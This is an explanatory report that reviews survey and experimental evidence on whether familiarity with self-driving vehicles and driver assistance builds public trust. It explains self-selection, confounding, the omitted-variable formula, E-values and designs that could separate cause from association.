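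The consistency across regions is the strongest part of this evidence, because the significance tests are unreliable. In the states around the Great Lakes, people with and without prior knowledge both averaged exactly 3 for trust, yet Othman reports a statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.017), which is impossible when the averages are equal. He also gives no group sizes, so we can't tell how many people each "a lot" represents.

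Othman suggests that people who know a lot have come across more bad news about the vehicles, but he did not ask what news they followed. Other things could produce the same curve:

- People may learn the selling points first and the limitations later. A short article explains that the vehicles could prevent crashes, and it takes longer reading to find out how they cope with snow or roadworks.
- "A lot" may combine very different people. An engineer would choose it, and so might somebody who has read about every crash because they already disliked the idea.
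- Confident people may claim to know a lot whatever they know, and they may also be confident in their own driving and see less need for a replacement.

In the first of these explanations, knowledge itself lowers trust among the people who know the most, while the other two could hold even if knowledge changed nobody's mind.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) also reports a curve, from an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries on using AI to identify things in a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much (automation bias), and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. This pattern is weaker than the fall Othman found, and it resembles the Pittsburgh ratings, in which most of the difference in perceived safety was at the low end of familiarity. *What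 is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports less automation bias among people at the US Military Academy than among the general public. Training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but the academy selects its members, so they will differ from the public in many other ways.

### Knowledge compared with perceived risks and benefits

Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, compared knowledge with many other possible predictors of trust. They surveyed 1,457 young adults with an average age of 21, most of whom were connected with a large US university and 74% of whom were female. They reduced the answers to 130 items covering personality, driving habits, attitudes to technology, and the risks and benefits of self-driving vehicles. A machine-learning model used these items to classify people as having high or low trust, with 86% accuracy. The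 researchers then calculated how much each item contributed to the predictions.

Of the top 20 predictors, 12 concerned risks and benefits. The person's overall view of the balance between risks and benefits ranked first, followed by the belief that the vehicles can reduce crashes. Knowing what the vehicles are for ranked 13th, and having ridden in one ranked 20th. Experience with driver assistance was not in the top 20. A model that used only the risks and benefits was 85% accurate, almost as accurate as the full model, while a model without them was 74% accurate.

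Part of this follows from how Kaufman and colleagues measured trust. They combined ten questions, including whether using a self-driving vehicle would be dangerous and whether it would be a good idea. People who said that the risks outweigh the benefits had largely answered those two questions already. The questions about knowledge didn't overlap with trust in this way. Knowledge was also self-rated, with people agreeing or disagreeing with statements about what they knew.

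Self-rated knowledge predicted trust better in the survey by Ayoub and colleagues, whose 1,054 US adults covered a wider range of ages. It ranked fourth as a predictor, behind perceived benefit, perceived risk and how exciting people find driving. The correlation between knowledge and trust was 0.41, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.61 for benefit and −0.37 for risk. Trust rose with knowledge along the whole seven-point scale.

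Among people who rated their knowledge highly, those who saw *more* risk in the vehicles trusted them more, which is a reason to treat these results with caution. Ayoub and colleagues think that knowledge changes how people balance risk against trust. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This would inflate the 0.41, because the knowledge and trust scales both ran from "extremely low" to "extremely high".

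### Owners of driver assistance

Far more people have used lane keeping or adaptive cruise control than have ridden in a robotaxi, so driver assistance is the related technology that might matter most. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) gives results from a survey by AAA:

| Feature | Owners who trust it | Non-owners who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning or lane keeping | 84% | 50% |
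| Adaptive cruise control | 73% | 47% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 71% | 44% |

AAA calculated that owners were on average 75% more likely to trust the features, compared with 68% in its 2019 survey. These relative differences sound larger than the percentage-point gaps in the table. For adaptive cruise control, 73% is 26 percentage points higher than 47%, but 55% higher in relative terms.

AAA drew two doubtful conclusions: that using the features makes people more comfortable with them, and that such experience will prepare people for fully self-driving cars.

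Owners differ from non-owners before they use the feature. In the 2016 survey, 84% of the drivers who didn't want such features on their next car said they trusted their own driving more than the technology. If people who distrust lane keeping avoid buying it, owners will trust it more than non-owners do, even if using it changes nobody's mind. A buyer who paid extra for something may also be reluctant to call it untrustworthy.

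Selection by purchase can explain only part of owners' trust in these features, though, because they often come with the car. *New and used vehicle buyers' awareness, understanding, and trust* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023) found that 49% of new-car buyers said crash-avoidance features had little or no influence on their choice of car, according to the summary in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026). Another 31% had only considered cars that had them. So some owners probably did come to trust the features through use, but AAA's comparison doesn't show how many.

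Trust in a driver-assistance feature may not carry over to a vehicle without a driver. A driver can take over the steering when lane keeping drifts, but a robotaxi passenger can't, so a large part of trusting a robotaxi is trusting it to drive safely without that backup. AAA's figures show little sign that trust has carried over. About three in four drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2016, and 71% of Americans still were in 2019. AAA thinks that well-publicised incidents with test vehicles in 2018 kept opinion from improving, which could have masked a gain in trust from experience with driver assistance.

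### Do owners know more?

AAA recommends education as well as experience, assuming that people who understand the technology will be more receptive to it. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested this assumption with 102 owners of adaptive cruise control or lane keeping and 262 drivers who had never used either. Participants judged 51 items about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, covering what the systems can do and where they have difficulty, and rated their confidence in each answer.

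DeGuzman and Donmez distinguished people's ability to tell true capabilities from false ones from their general tendency to say that a system can do something, whether or not it can. An ordinary test score mixes the two. They measured the ability as roughly the chance that a person puts more confidence in a true capability than in a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Owners trusted the systems more than non-owners did, but they did not know significantly more about them. Owners scored 0.62 on adaptive cruise control and non-owners scored 0.59, while both groups scored 0.64 on lane keeping. Owners were, however, more inclined to answer yes. About 37% of owners and 35% of non-owners wrongly believed that lane keeping would swerve to avoid a collision.

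DeGuzman and Donmez found that non-owners who could better tell what the systems do trusted them less (correlations of −0.29 for adaptive cruise control and −0.17 for lane keeping), while non-owners who were inclined to say yes trusted them more. They found neither link among owners, although they had too few owners of lane keeping to detect one of that size. How owners learned may also matter, since those who had learned about lane keeping by trial and error trusted it less than other owners did. This fits the idea that people discover a system's weaknesses by using it.

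Even if knowing more goes with less trust, surveys often find the opposite, probably because most of them ask people how much they think they know. In *Propensity to trust technology and subjective, but not objective, knowledge predict trust*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) found that people's own view of their knowledge predicted trust in driver assistance, but their objective knowledge did not. Similarly, in the survey by Horowitz and colleagues, people's reported use of AI predicted support, but their answers to questions about AI did not.

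More recent testing confirms that people judge their own knowledge poorly. In August and September 2025, Mason and colleagues gave a 28-item true-or-false test to 3,466 US drivers who had recently driven a car with driver assistance. One false item was that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent. Drivers who had bought their cars new rated their understanding higher than those who had bought used, but they scored no better. The two groups had similar attitudes to the systems, so in this case the drivers who thought they knew more did not trust the systems noticeably more.

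Even when researchers test people's knowledge, more of it does not always go with lower trust. Reagan and colleagues asked car buyers to describe their driver-assistance features, and those who gave an acceptable description trusted the features more. This test probably measured a different kind of knowledge from DeGuzman and Donmez's long questionnaire. Describing adaptive cruise control requires little more than knowing its purpose, while the questionnaire also covered where it fails. People may gain trust when they learn what a system does and lose some when they learn its limits. That would produce a peak like Othman's if knowing "a bit" mostly means knowing a system's purpose and knowing "a lot" includes knowing its failures.

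## Why a survey association does not show that familiarity builds trust

In most of the surveys described so far, people who say they know more about self-driving vehicles also view them more favourably. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites work in which people with earlier exposure were more likely to accept the vehicles, and concludes that familiarity helps shape attitudes. That conclusion treats the link as causal, but the same link would appear if people who already trusted the vehicles sought them out, if a third factor produced both the trust and the exposure, or if the link came from how researchers chose and questioned people. All three may affect the same survey.

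### Trust can come first

People choose whether to take a robotaxi. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 56% of 1,542 US adults said they were "not very likely" or "not likely at all" to try a service such as Waymo if they had access to one. When a service opens in a new city, most of its early passengers will come from those more willing to try it. They will be more comfortable with the vehicles than their neighbours are, even if riding does not change their views.

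Self-selection produces reverse causation when people try self-driving vehicles because they already trust them. Free trials have the same problem. *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point*, from the Singapore university SUTD, describes residents signing up to try the technology, so a survey of those passengers would mostly reach people who liked the idea enough to sign up.

People also choose what to read. In 2020, PAVE, a coalition of companies and nonprofits that promotes public understanding of the technology, sponsored a poll of 1,200 US adults. *Look Closer at Autonomous Vehicle Perceptions*, by PAVE's director (Andringa, 2020), reports that 7% said they knew a lot about the death in Tempe. Of these, 43% would join a waiting list for a self-driving vehicle, compared with 19% of those who said they knew a little and 13% of those who said they knew nothing. Andringa concludes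 that the more people know about the vehicles, "both good and bad", the more likely they are to trust them.

It is much more likely that people who were already keen on self-driving cars followed the story closely than that learning how a test car killed a pedestrian made people want one. They may also have picked up other, more reassuring knowledge along the way, as Andringa would presumably reply, but the poll can't separate the effect of that knowledge from their earlier enthusiasm. The group is also small, since 7% of 1,200 is only 84 people.

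### Age, sex, income and interest in technology

A confounder is a third factor that affects both exposure and trust. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. They found that about 7% had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, and that these riders were an unusual group.

| Group | Had ridden | Comparison group | Had ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
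| Men | 10.2% | Women | 4.1% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 12.8% | Aged 65 and over | 1.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% | Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
| Highest household income | 12.6% | Lowest household income | 3.4% |

Men, younger adults and people with higher incomes also felt more comfortable with the vehicles. People with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to feel comfortable as people with a high-school education or less. For example, a 30-year-old software developer in San Francisco who can afford robotaxis, lives where they operate and buys every new gadget has probably ridden in one. A 70-year-old retired farmer in Nebraska who fits none of that description probably hasn't. The developer probably also trusts robotaxis more than the farmer does, and would have done so before her first ride.

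Batur and Pendyala found a bigger gap in attitudes between riders and non-riders than between men and women, and they write that experience "shapes attitudes more strongly than any other demographic factor". But a big gap could equally arise because people who already trust self-driving vehicles are much more likely to ride in them.

Where people live is harder to classify. In *Future of Transportation*, Neiss reports that people in the western states were more comfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle, based on an April 2026 survey of 666 US adults. Most robotaxi services operated in the West at the time. If westerners are more comfortable because they like new technology more, region is a confounder. But if they are more comfortable because they see robotaxis every day, region is part of the exposure, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect being studied.

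Interest in technology may matter more than any of these, and surveys seldom measure it well. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports that people who were more eager to adopt new technologies trusted automated vehicles more. Horowitz and colleagues found that frequent ride-hailing users were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, which likewise suggests that interest in technology matters.

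### Ratings that rise together

Suppose two colleagues know equally little about self-driving vehicles and trust them equally. One prefers high numbers and rates both her knowledge and her trust at 6 out of 7. The other prefers lower ones and rates both at 4. With enough pairs like this in a survey, the ratings will be correlated even though knowledge and trust are unrelated. Researchers call this shared-method bias because it arises when they measure both things in the same way. If such a habit accounts for a quarter of the variation in each rating, it alone creates a correlation of 0.25.

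The PAVE poll gives a reason to be wary of self-rated knowledge. Respondents rated their knowledge of self-driving vehicles at −21 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. Owners of cars with remote parking rated theirs at 29, among the highest in the poll. Yet 59% of these owners believed that they could own a completely driverless vehicle "today", in 2020, compared with 19% of all respondents. Perhaps they were inclined to answer yes, or perhaps their cars had led them to overestimate the technology. Either way, their high ratings don't indicate much knowledge.

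Answer styles probably matter less when a survey measures exposure by asking whether people have ridden in a self-driving vehicle, since that is a factual question. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to agree that AI-powered transport is more reliable. But the two groups were about equally likely to want manual control in an emergency and to want communities to have a say. If riders tended to agree with any statement, they would have agreed more with those statements too, so a habit of agreeing can't explain much of the gap on reliability.

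### Samples of interested people

The Pittsburgh volunteers mostly followed the subject in the news. Researchers who look for robotaxi users face a similar problem. Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed people in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. In October 2024 they handed out 600 questionnaires at more than 40 of its pick-up and drop-off points and got 221 back. An online survey the following March added 211 responses. After they removed hurried and incomplete answers, 336 respondents remained, 60% of whom had ridden in a robotaxi.

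Cai and Wang met riders at robotaxi pick-up points, where people who tried a robotaxi once and hated it are unlikely to be. The riders in their sample will therefore include too many satisfied customers. Ride-hailing drivers, who saw the robotaxis as competitors, were reluctant to take part, and about 20% responded, compared with about half of other people. Two-thirds of the sample agreed that the technology is reliable and stable, but the share among everyone in Wuhan could be much lower.

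### The omitted-variable formula

A simple formula gives the size of the error from leaving out a confounder. Suppose a researcher wants to know how riding affects trust and believes that interest in technology is the only confounder. She would like to fit this equation to her survey:

trust = a + b × riding + c × interest + error

But her survey did not ask about interest, so she has to fit a shorter one:

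trust = a* + b* × riding + error*

*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) aptly calls these the regression you want and the regression you have. Their results differ in a predictable way:

b* = b + c × d

The symbols mean the following:

- *trust* is a person's rating, here from 1 to 5.
- *riding* is 1 for someone who has ridden in a self-driving vehicle and 0 for someone who hasn't.
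- *interest* is a person's interest in technology, here from 0 to 10.
- *a* and *a** are the starting points, or predicted trust when everything else in the equation is 0.
- *b* is the difference in trust between riders and non-riders who are equally interested in technology. This is what she wants.
- *b** is the plain difference in average trust between riders and non-riders. This is what she gets.
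- *c* is the extra trust that goes with each extra point of interest, among people who are alike in whether they have ridden.
- *d* is how much more interested riders are than non-riders, on average.
- *error* and *error** stand for everything else that makes one person's trust differ from another's.

Statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022).

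In an invented example with no extreme numbers, riders trust the vehicles 1.2 points more than non-riders do (b*), each extra point of interest goes with 0.3 more points of trust (c), and riders are 3 points more interested (d). Interest then accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the 1.2 points, which leaves 0.3 points for the ride.

If either c or d is zero, leaving out the confounder does not bias the estimate. If one is positive and the other negative, the survey will understate the benefit of exposure. For example, cyclists who ride downtown every day meet more test cars and may also be warier of cars in general. A survey that ignores how much people cycle could then underestimate how much contact with test cars reassures people.

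The formula can also show that a confounder is too weak to explain much of a gap. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders said they would be comfortable riding alone, a gap of 51 percentage points. If half the population is male, the riding rates for men and women imply that about 71% of riders were men, compared with 48% of non-riders, so d is 0.23. Even if men were 20 points more likely than equally experienced women to feel comfortable, sex would account for only 0.23 × 20, or about 5 of the 51 points. To explain most of the gap, a confounder would have to differ between riders and non-riders much more than sex does.

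### What controls leave behind

Researchers usually respond by measuring the suspected confounders and including them in the equation as controls. This removes the bias only if they measure every confounder well. Suppose the researcher in the example adds a question about interest in technology, but half of the variation in the answers within each group, riders and non-riders, is noise. Half of the 0.9 points of bias then stays in her estimate. She will report that, after controlling for interest, riders' trust is 0.75 points higher than non-riders', when the right figure is 0.3.

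Controlling for interest in technology can also hide part of a ride's effect on trust. A good ride may make a person more interested in technology in general, and comparing riders with equally interested non-riders then leaves out any trust gained through that added interest. To decide whether to control for interest, the researcher needs to know how interested people were before they rode, but she has no such measure because she questioned them only once.

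Demographic controls do not capture what people thought of self-driving vehicles beforehand. Two men may be the same age, have the same income and education, and live on the same street, yet one of them books a robotaxi because he has always liked the idea.

### Pew's 5%

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults whether they "ever ride in a driverless car". 5% said yes, 93% said no and 2% were not sure. Pew drew its respondents from a panel that represents the adult population, so this survey avoids the problem with volunteers in Pittsburgh and Wuhan. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* that 40% of riders said they would feel extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders.

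For every 100 adults, leaving out the two who were not sure, that works out as follows.

| | Extremely or very comfortable | Less comfortable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Have not ridden | 4.65 | 88.35 | 93 |
| Total | 6.65 | 91.35 | 98 |

If riding changed nobody's mind, the two comfortable riders were already comfortable before their first ride. Then 2 of the 6.65 comfortable people (30%) went on to ride, compared with 3 of the 91.35 others (3.3%), so comfortable people would have ridden at about nine times the rate of everyone else.

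A ratio of nine is plausible. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden at more than eleven times the rate of those over 65, and discomfort is a more direct reason not to ride than age. In Pew's survey, 43% of adults said they would be "not at all comfortable" in a driverless car, and few of them have probably ordered one.

The 30% is harder to believe than the ratio. Robotaxis operated in only a handful of US cities when Pew carried out the survey. For nearly a third of all Americans comfortable with self-driving vehicles to have ridden in one, they would have to be heavily concentrated in those cities or have sought out robotaxis while travelling. Enthusiasts do both to some extent, but self-selection would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole gap. It seems more likely to explain a large part of it.

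The survey can't show how large that part is. The next table gives three possible histories, each of which would produce Pew's figures. For simplicity, no ride in any of them makes a comfortable person uncomfortable.

| Riders comfortable beforehand, per 100 adults | Comfortable people who then rode | Other people who then rode | Uncomfortable riders whom the ride won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 3.3% | None of 3 |
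| 1 | 18% | 4.3% | 1 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.75 of 4.75 |

In the top row, riding has no effect on comfort. In the bottom row, prior comfort does not affect who rides, and riding makes more than a third of the uncomfortable riders comfortable. In the middle row, comfortable people ride at about four times the rate of others, which is quite ordinary self-selection, and riding still has a substantial effect. Knowing how the riders felt beforehand would be enough to choose between the rows.

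The wording of Pew's question may also have widened the gap. A person who took one ride and disliked it could reasonably answer "no" to "Do you ever ride". James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 10% of people said yes when Gallup asked in October 2025 whether they had *ever* ridden in a driverless car. That is twice Pew's share, four months earlier. Some of Gallup's respondents may have been thinking of driver assistance. But if Pew's question left one-time riders out of its count of riders, it probably left out more who disliked the ride than who liked it.

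### The E-value

Epidemiologists have a standard way to judge whether a confounder could explain away a link. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value, which is the smallest ratio by which an unmeasured confounder would need to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome to account for everything. For an observed ratio RR greater than 1,

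E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In Pew's survey, riders were eight times as likely as non-riders to be extremely or very comfortable (40% against 5%), so the E-value is 8 + √(8 × 7), or about 15.5. VanderWeele and Ding also advise calculating the E-value for the lower end of the margin of error. With roughly 256 riders in the sample, the true ratio could be as low as about 6, which gives an E-value of about 11.5. Both are very high by the standards of epidemiology. VanderWeele and Ding cite a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed babies to die of respiratory infections, and they consider its E-value of 7.2 reasonably strong evidence of a real effect.

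The E-value comes from a more general formula for the largest factor, B, by which a confounder could inflate the observed ratio:

B = (RR₁ × RR₂) / (RR₁ + RR₂ − 1)

Here RR₁ is how many times more likely the outcome is at one level of the confounder than at another, among people with the same exposure. RR₂ is how many times more common a level of the confounder is among exposed people than among unexposed people. B can never exceed the smaller of RR₁ and RR₂. For example, people with graduate degrees were about three times as likely as the least educated to feel comfortable. If RR₁ for education is 3, education can inflate the ratio by at most a factor of 3, however much riders and non-riders differ in education. That would leave a ratio of at least 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, for other explanations. The E-value therefore helps rule out the suggestion that Pew's riders are comfortable merely because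 they are better educated.

The E-value is much less reassuring about the attitude people held beforehand. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to compare the E-value with specific confounders they have reason to suspect, and the main one here is earlier comfort. If riding changes nobody's attitude, the people who are comfortable now are the same people who were comfortable before, so RR₁ is infinite and B equals RR₂. Earlier comfort would then need to be only eight times as common among riders as among non-riders to explain the association, as in the top row of the table above. The figure of 15.5 applies when the confounder is linked equally strongly to riding and to present comfort, but earlier comfort is linked to present comfort about as strongly as any confounder could be.

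The E-value also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Batur and Pendyala counted people who were "somewhat comfortable" as comfortable, which gives a ratio of 72% to 21%, or 3.4, and an E-value of 6.3. Yet for self-selection to explain their whole gap, comfortable people would need to have ridden at about eight times the rate of others, almost the same multiple as in Pew's survey.

### Arrows in structural equation models

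Many researchers analyse a single survey with a structural equation model. The model first combines related answers into measures of underlying attitudes. For example, questions about reliability, safety and data might together measure "trust". The researcher then draws arrows from supposed causes to effects, and the software estimates the strength of each arrow. Readers of the diagram can easily forget that the researcher chose the arrows.

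Suppose a researcher assumes that experience increases trust, with a strength of 0.5, and that trust increases intention to ride, with a strength of 0.6. This model implies a correlation between experience and intention of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The implied correlation is the same if people who intend to ride come to trust the vehicles and then seek experience, or if trust comes first and produces both experience and intention. If the correlation in the survey is 0.30, all three models fit perfectly, so measures of fit cannot distinguish them. For the same reason, researchers cannot tell from a single survey whether perceived safety produces trust or trust produces perceived safety.

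Cai and Wang's study in Wuhan shows that a model can fit well even when its largest estimates are unreliable. They used six factors, including trust, cost and education, to predict how often a person would rank the robotaxi first in ten imaginary trips. The model fits well by the usual measures. But its path from trust is negative, and its two largest positive paths, from cost sensitivity (0.79) and behavioural intention (0.29), have t-values of only 0.44 and 0.42. A t-value compares an estimate with its uncertainty, and researchers normally look for about 2. Cai and Wang describe these two factors as the strongest influences on adoption, although the effect of either could easily be zero.

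They also suggest that people in Wuhan trust robotaxis partly because they have seen them operating, but the six factors do not include having ridden in one. Robotaxi fares in Wuhan were about a third of taxi fares, which may have attracted passengers who did not particularly like the technology. Comparing these riders with similar people who had never ridden would have involved less self-selection than most comparisons of riders and non-riders.

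### Asking people what would change their minds

It may seem simpler to ask people what affects their trust. PAVE asked whether various things would make respondents trust self-driving vehicles more.

| "I would trust them more if..." | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| I better understood how the technology worked | 60% | 23% |
| I could experience a ride | 58% | 24% |
| they needed government approval, like a human driver's licence | 54% | 26% |
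| they moved cargo before they moved people | 51% | 27% |
| they only travelled at less than 25 mph | 25% | 51% |

PAVE, whose mission is to provide education and outreach, concluded that these are "the keys to improving trust". The first two rows appear to support that conclusion, but most respondents also said yes to government approval and to starting with cargo, by only slightly smaller margins. They may have been expressing a general wish for reassurance, though the last row shows that they didn't say yes to everything PAVE asked about.

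Understanding self-driving vehicles better might not make people trust them more. In DeGuzman and Donmez's survey, non-owners who were better at identifying what driver assistance can do trusted it less. People who say they would trust the vehicles more if they understood them probably expect the explanation to be comforting.

There is also good evidence that people answer this kind of question badly. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) tested questions that ask people how a piece of information changed their attitudes. In one experiment, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also randomly assigned other people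 to read about Cornish with or without the accusation. The accusation barely affected Democrats' support, which was already low, but lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale.

Graham and Coppock call the problem response substitution. People asked how much their attitude has changed often report their current attitude instead. In 20 comparisons with experiments, asking directly about change gave the wrong direction of effect 12 times, a count that the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* leaves unchanged. They recommend asking people for their present attitude and then what it would have been in different circumstances, which gave the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20. PAVE could have asked people how much they trust self-driving vehicles, and then how much they would trust them if they understood how the vehicles worked. The answers would still be guesses, but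 sceptics could record their scepticism before answering the second question.

In Cai and Wang's survey, 65% of people agreed with the statement "Media reports enhance my trust" in robotaxi technology. Almost the same share (66%) agreed that the technology is reliable and stable, so many people may have been using both statements to say that they like robotaxis. However, they seem to have had something more specific in mind, because when Cai and Wang grouped statements whose answers rise and fall together, the media statement did not clearly fit the trust group or any other. Even so, the answers don't show which reports people meant, or how much they would have trusted the technology without them. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said almost the reverse, that they trusted the vehicles partly because they had not seen reports of accidents.

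### Designs that could separate the explanations

A panel study questions the same people more than once and measures how their answers change, so traits that stay the same can't account for the result. An enthusiast who has always given high ratings, for example, will give them both times and show no change. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that their own survey could not show how opinions change, and Bedekar also calls for studies over time. But people's enthusiasm can grow for reasons other than familiarity. If a man's friends persuade him to trust self-driving vehicles in June and he rides in one in July, a panel that surveys him in May and August will make his new trust look like an effect of the ride.

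Such panels are rare. Kroesen, Milakis and van Wee (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, questioned a panel about changing opinions, but its members were experts. Academic Jobs' *Panel Study Illuminates Pathways from Social Trust to AI Acceptance* describes a study that twice questioned 650 people in Singapore about news and trust.

Repeated surveys of different people are more common, and they can at least show whether familiarity and trust rise together in a whole population. The two don't always do so. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020*, how well people thought they understood the vehicles hardly changed over the period, yet their attitudes improved. *How public interest and concerns about autonomous vehicles change over time* reports that around Puget Sound, in the north-western United States, fewer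 people were unfamiliar with the vehicles as the years passed, while concerns about them rose. These trends don't support an effect of familiarity, but they don't disprove one either, because much else changed in those years.

Randomly assigning volunteers to ride now or later deals with self-selection and with confounders, including those nobody thought to measure. Without randomisation, differences that existed before the ride can be mistaken for its effects. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* found that opinions before the ride already varied with age, income and earlier experience of the vehicles. To keep the comparison fair, researchers have to count everyone they offered a ride, including those who backed out at the last minute. Even then, the result applies only to people willing to sign up, not to those who would never agree to ride.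 Passengers may also give more favourable answers out of politeness because the ride was free.

In a staggered launch, companies open their services in different cities at different times, so researchers can compare a city that has the service with one that doesn't yet. Suppose 30% of residents in each of two cities trust the vehicles. A service opens in one, and a year later trust stands at 40% there and 36% in the other. The six-point rise in the second city presumably reflects national news and other influences on both cities, which leaves four points to attribute to the launch. Because the surveys cover all residents, the comparison doesn't depend on which of them chose to ride. But if companies launch first in cities where trust is already rising faster, some of the four points would have come anyway, so researchers need several earlier surveys to check that trust in the two cities had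 been moving in parallel.

Cross-sectional surveys remain the best way to find out how common an opinion is and who holds it. Only a large representative survey could have established that about one American in twenty had ridden in a driverless car by early 2026, or that most would be uncomfortable doing so. A robotaxi company can use the link between familiarity and trust to predict who its first customers will be, without knowing why they trust the vehicles. But a city deciding whether to pay for demonstration rides needs to know whether familiarity builds trust, because it would be giving the rides to people who haven't sought them out.

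## What changes when people ride in a self-driving vehicle

Pew asked riders how comfortable they felt, but not how they had felt before their first ride. Several research teams have surveyed people before and after a ride, and trust rose in most of these studies. None of the teams randomly assigned people to ride or wait, so something other than the ride may have caused part of the increase.

### First rides with nobody in the driver's seat

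*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied something close to an ordinary robotaxi trip. In late 2023, 30 people who had never ridden in a self-driving vehicle travelled through Guangzhou, China, in a commercial taxi run by Pony.ai. They rode for about 40 minutes over 15 kilometres of city streets. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, though two experimenters rode along. The passengers were 18 to 36 years old, and 20 of them were men.

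Before and after the trip, the passengers rated six statements about trust from 1 to 7. Their average rating rose by 0.74 points (margin of error 0.34 to 1.13), or about 12% of the scale's range. Among the 20 who held a driving licence, the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Changes in the wording of the questions may account for some of the gain. Before riding, people rated the statement "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards they rated "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". They went from predicting how they would feel in an unfamiliar vehicle to reporting how they felt during 40 minutes in which nothing went wrong. Someone who still has doubts about the next trip could therefore give the second statement a higher rating. Four of the six statements changed in this way. The other two, about avoiding the vehicles in complex traffic and in terrible weather, kept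 the same wording, so a separate result for those two would have been more informative.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether people would choose a self-driving taxi over an ordinary one, including at a higher price. Men's willingness rose by 0.69 points, while women's did not clearly change. The study included only ten women, so this difference needs to be replicated before a company bases its marketing on it.

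*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, reports how trust changed during the trip. Thirty first-time passengers spoke their thoughts aloud and rated their trust every two minutes. Trust went up and down for 16, trended upwards for 11, stayed constant for two and fell for one.

The two papers probably describe mostly the same people. The operator, trip length, gender split and ethics approval number are the same in both, and the average ages are 25.17 and 25.23. If so, the second paper does not independently confirm the first. It would also mean that an experimenter asked the passengers about trust some 20 times between the two questionnaires, so they almost certainly knew what the study was about.

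### Two hundred metres at a conference

*The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* has the largest table of before-and-after answers, but the ride was much shorter. It reports on 166 people who tried a university's test car at a 2019 conference on automated vehicles in Florida. Groups of up to four passengers went twice round a route of about 200 metres, with a human in the driver's seat ready to take over. The passengers were older and richer than the average American and knew more about the technology.

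| Is the technology safe? | Before the ride | After the ride |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree | 13 | 7 |
| Neutral | 81 | 28 |
| Agree | 50 | 79 |
| Strongly agree | 22 | 52 |

After two laps of a 200-metre course, the share who agreed or strongly agreed rose from 43% to 79%, and the average score on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 3.49 to 4.06. That is a large increase for such a short ride, particularly among people who already knew the field.

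*Effect of riding experience on changing opinions* (Li, Shi and Li, 2024) analysed another question from the same demonstration. On one of the two laps, the car stopped at a portable traffic light and waited for green. On the other, it sent a radio signal that turned the light green, so the car could drive straight through. Engineers call a self-driving vehicle that communicates this way a connected vehicle. Passengers rated how safe they thought connected vehicles were before and after the ride. Of the 159 who fully completed the form, 51 gave a higher rating after the ride, 28 gave a lower one and 80 did not change.

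An imbalance of 51 to 28 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But if each of these people moved by a single step, the average rose by just 0.14 points, a quarter of the gain on the other question. Li and colleagues think the communication with traffic lights may have worried people, even though it made the ride smoother. That seems plausible, because passengers can see a red light and feel the car stop for it, but they have to trust a radio signal they can't perceive.

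### What a waiting group would add

If researchers randomly chose half the volunteers to ride only after the second questionnaire, any change in that group's answers between the two questionnaires could not be due to riding.

The main reason to want a control group is that passengers may give the answers they think their hosts want, which psychologists call a demand effect. News and fashion matter less, because they rarely change anyone's mind within 40 minutes. In Florida, the laboratory that had developed the car also ran the survey. Passengers filled in half of a questionnaire before the ride and the other half afterward on the same form, so they could probably see their earlier answers and give more favorable ones if they wanted to be encouraging.

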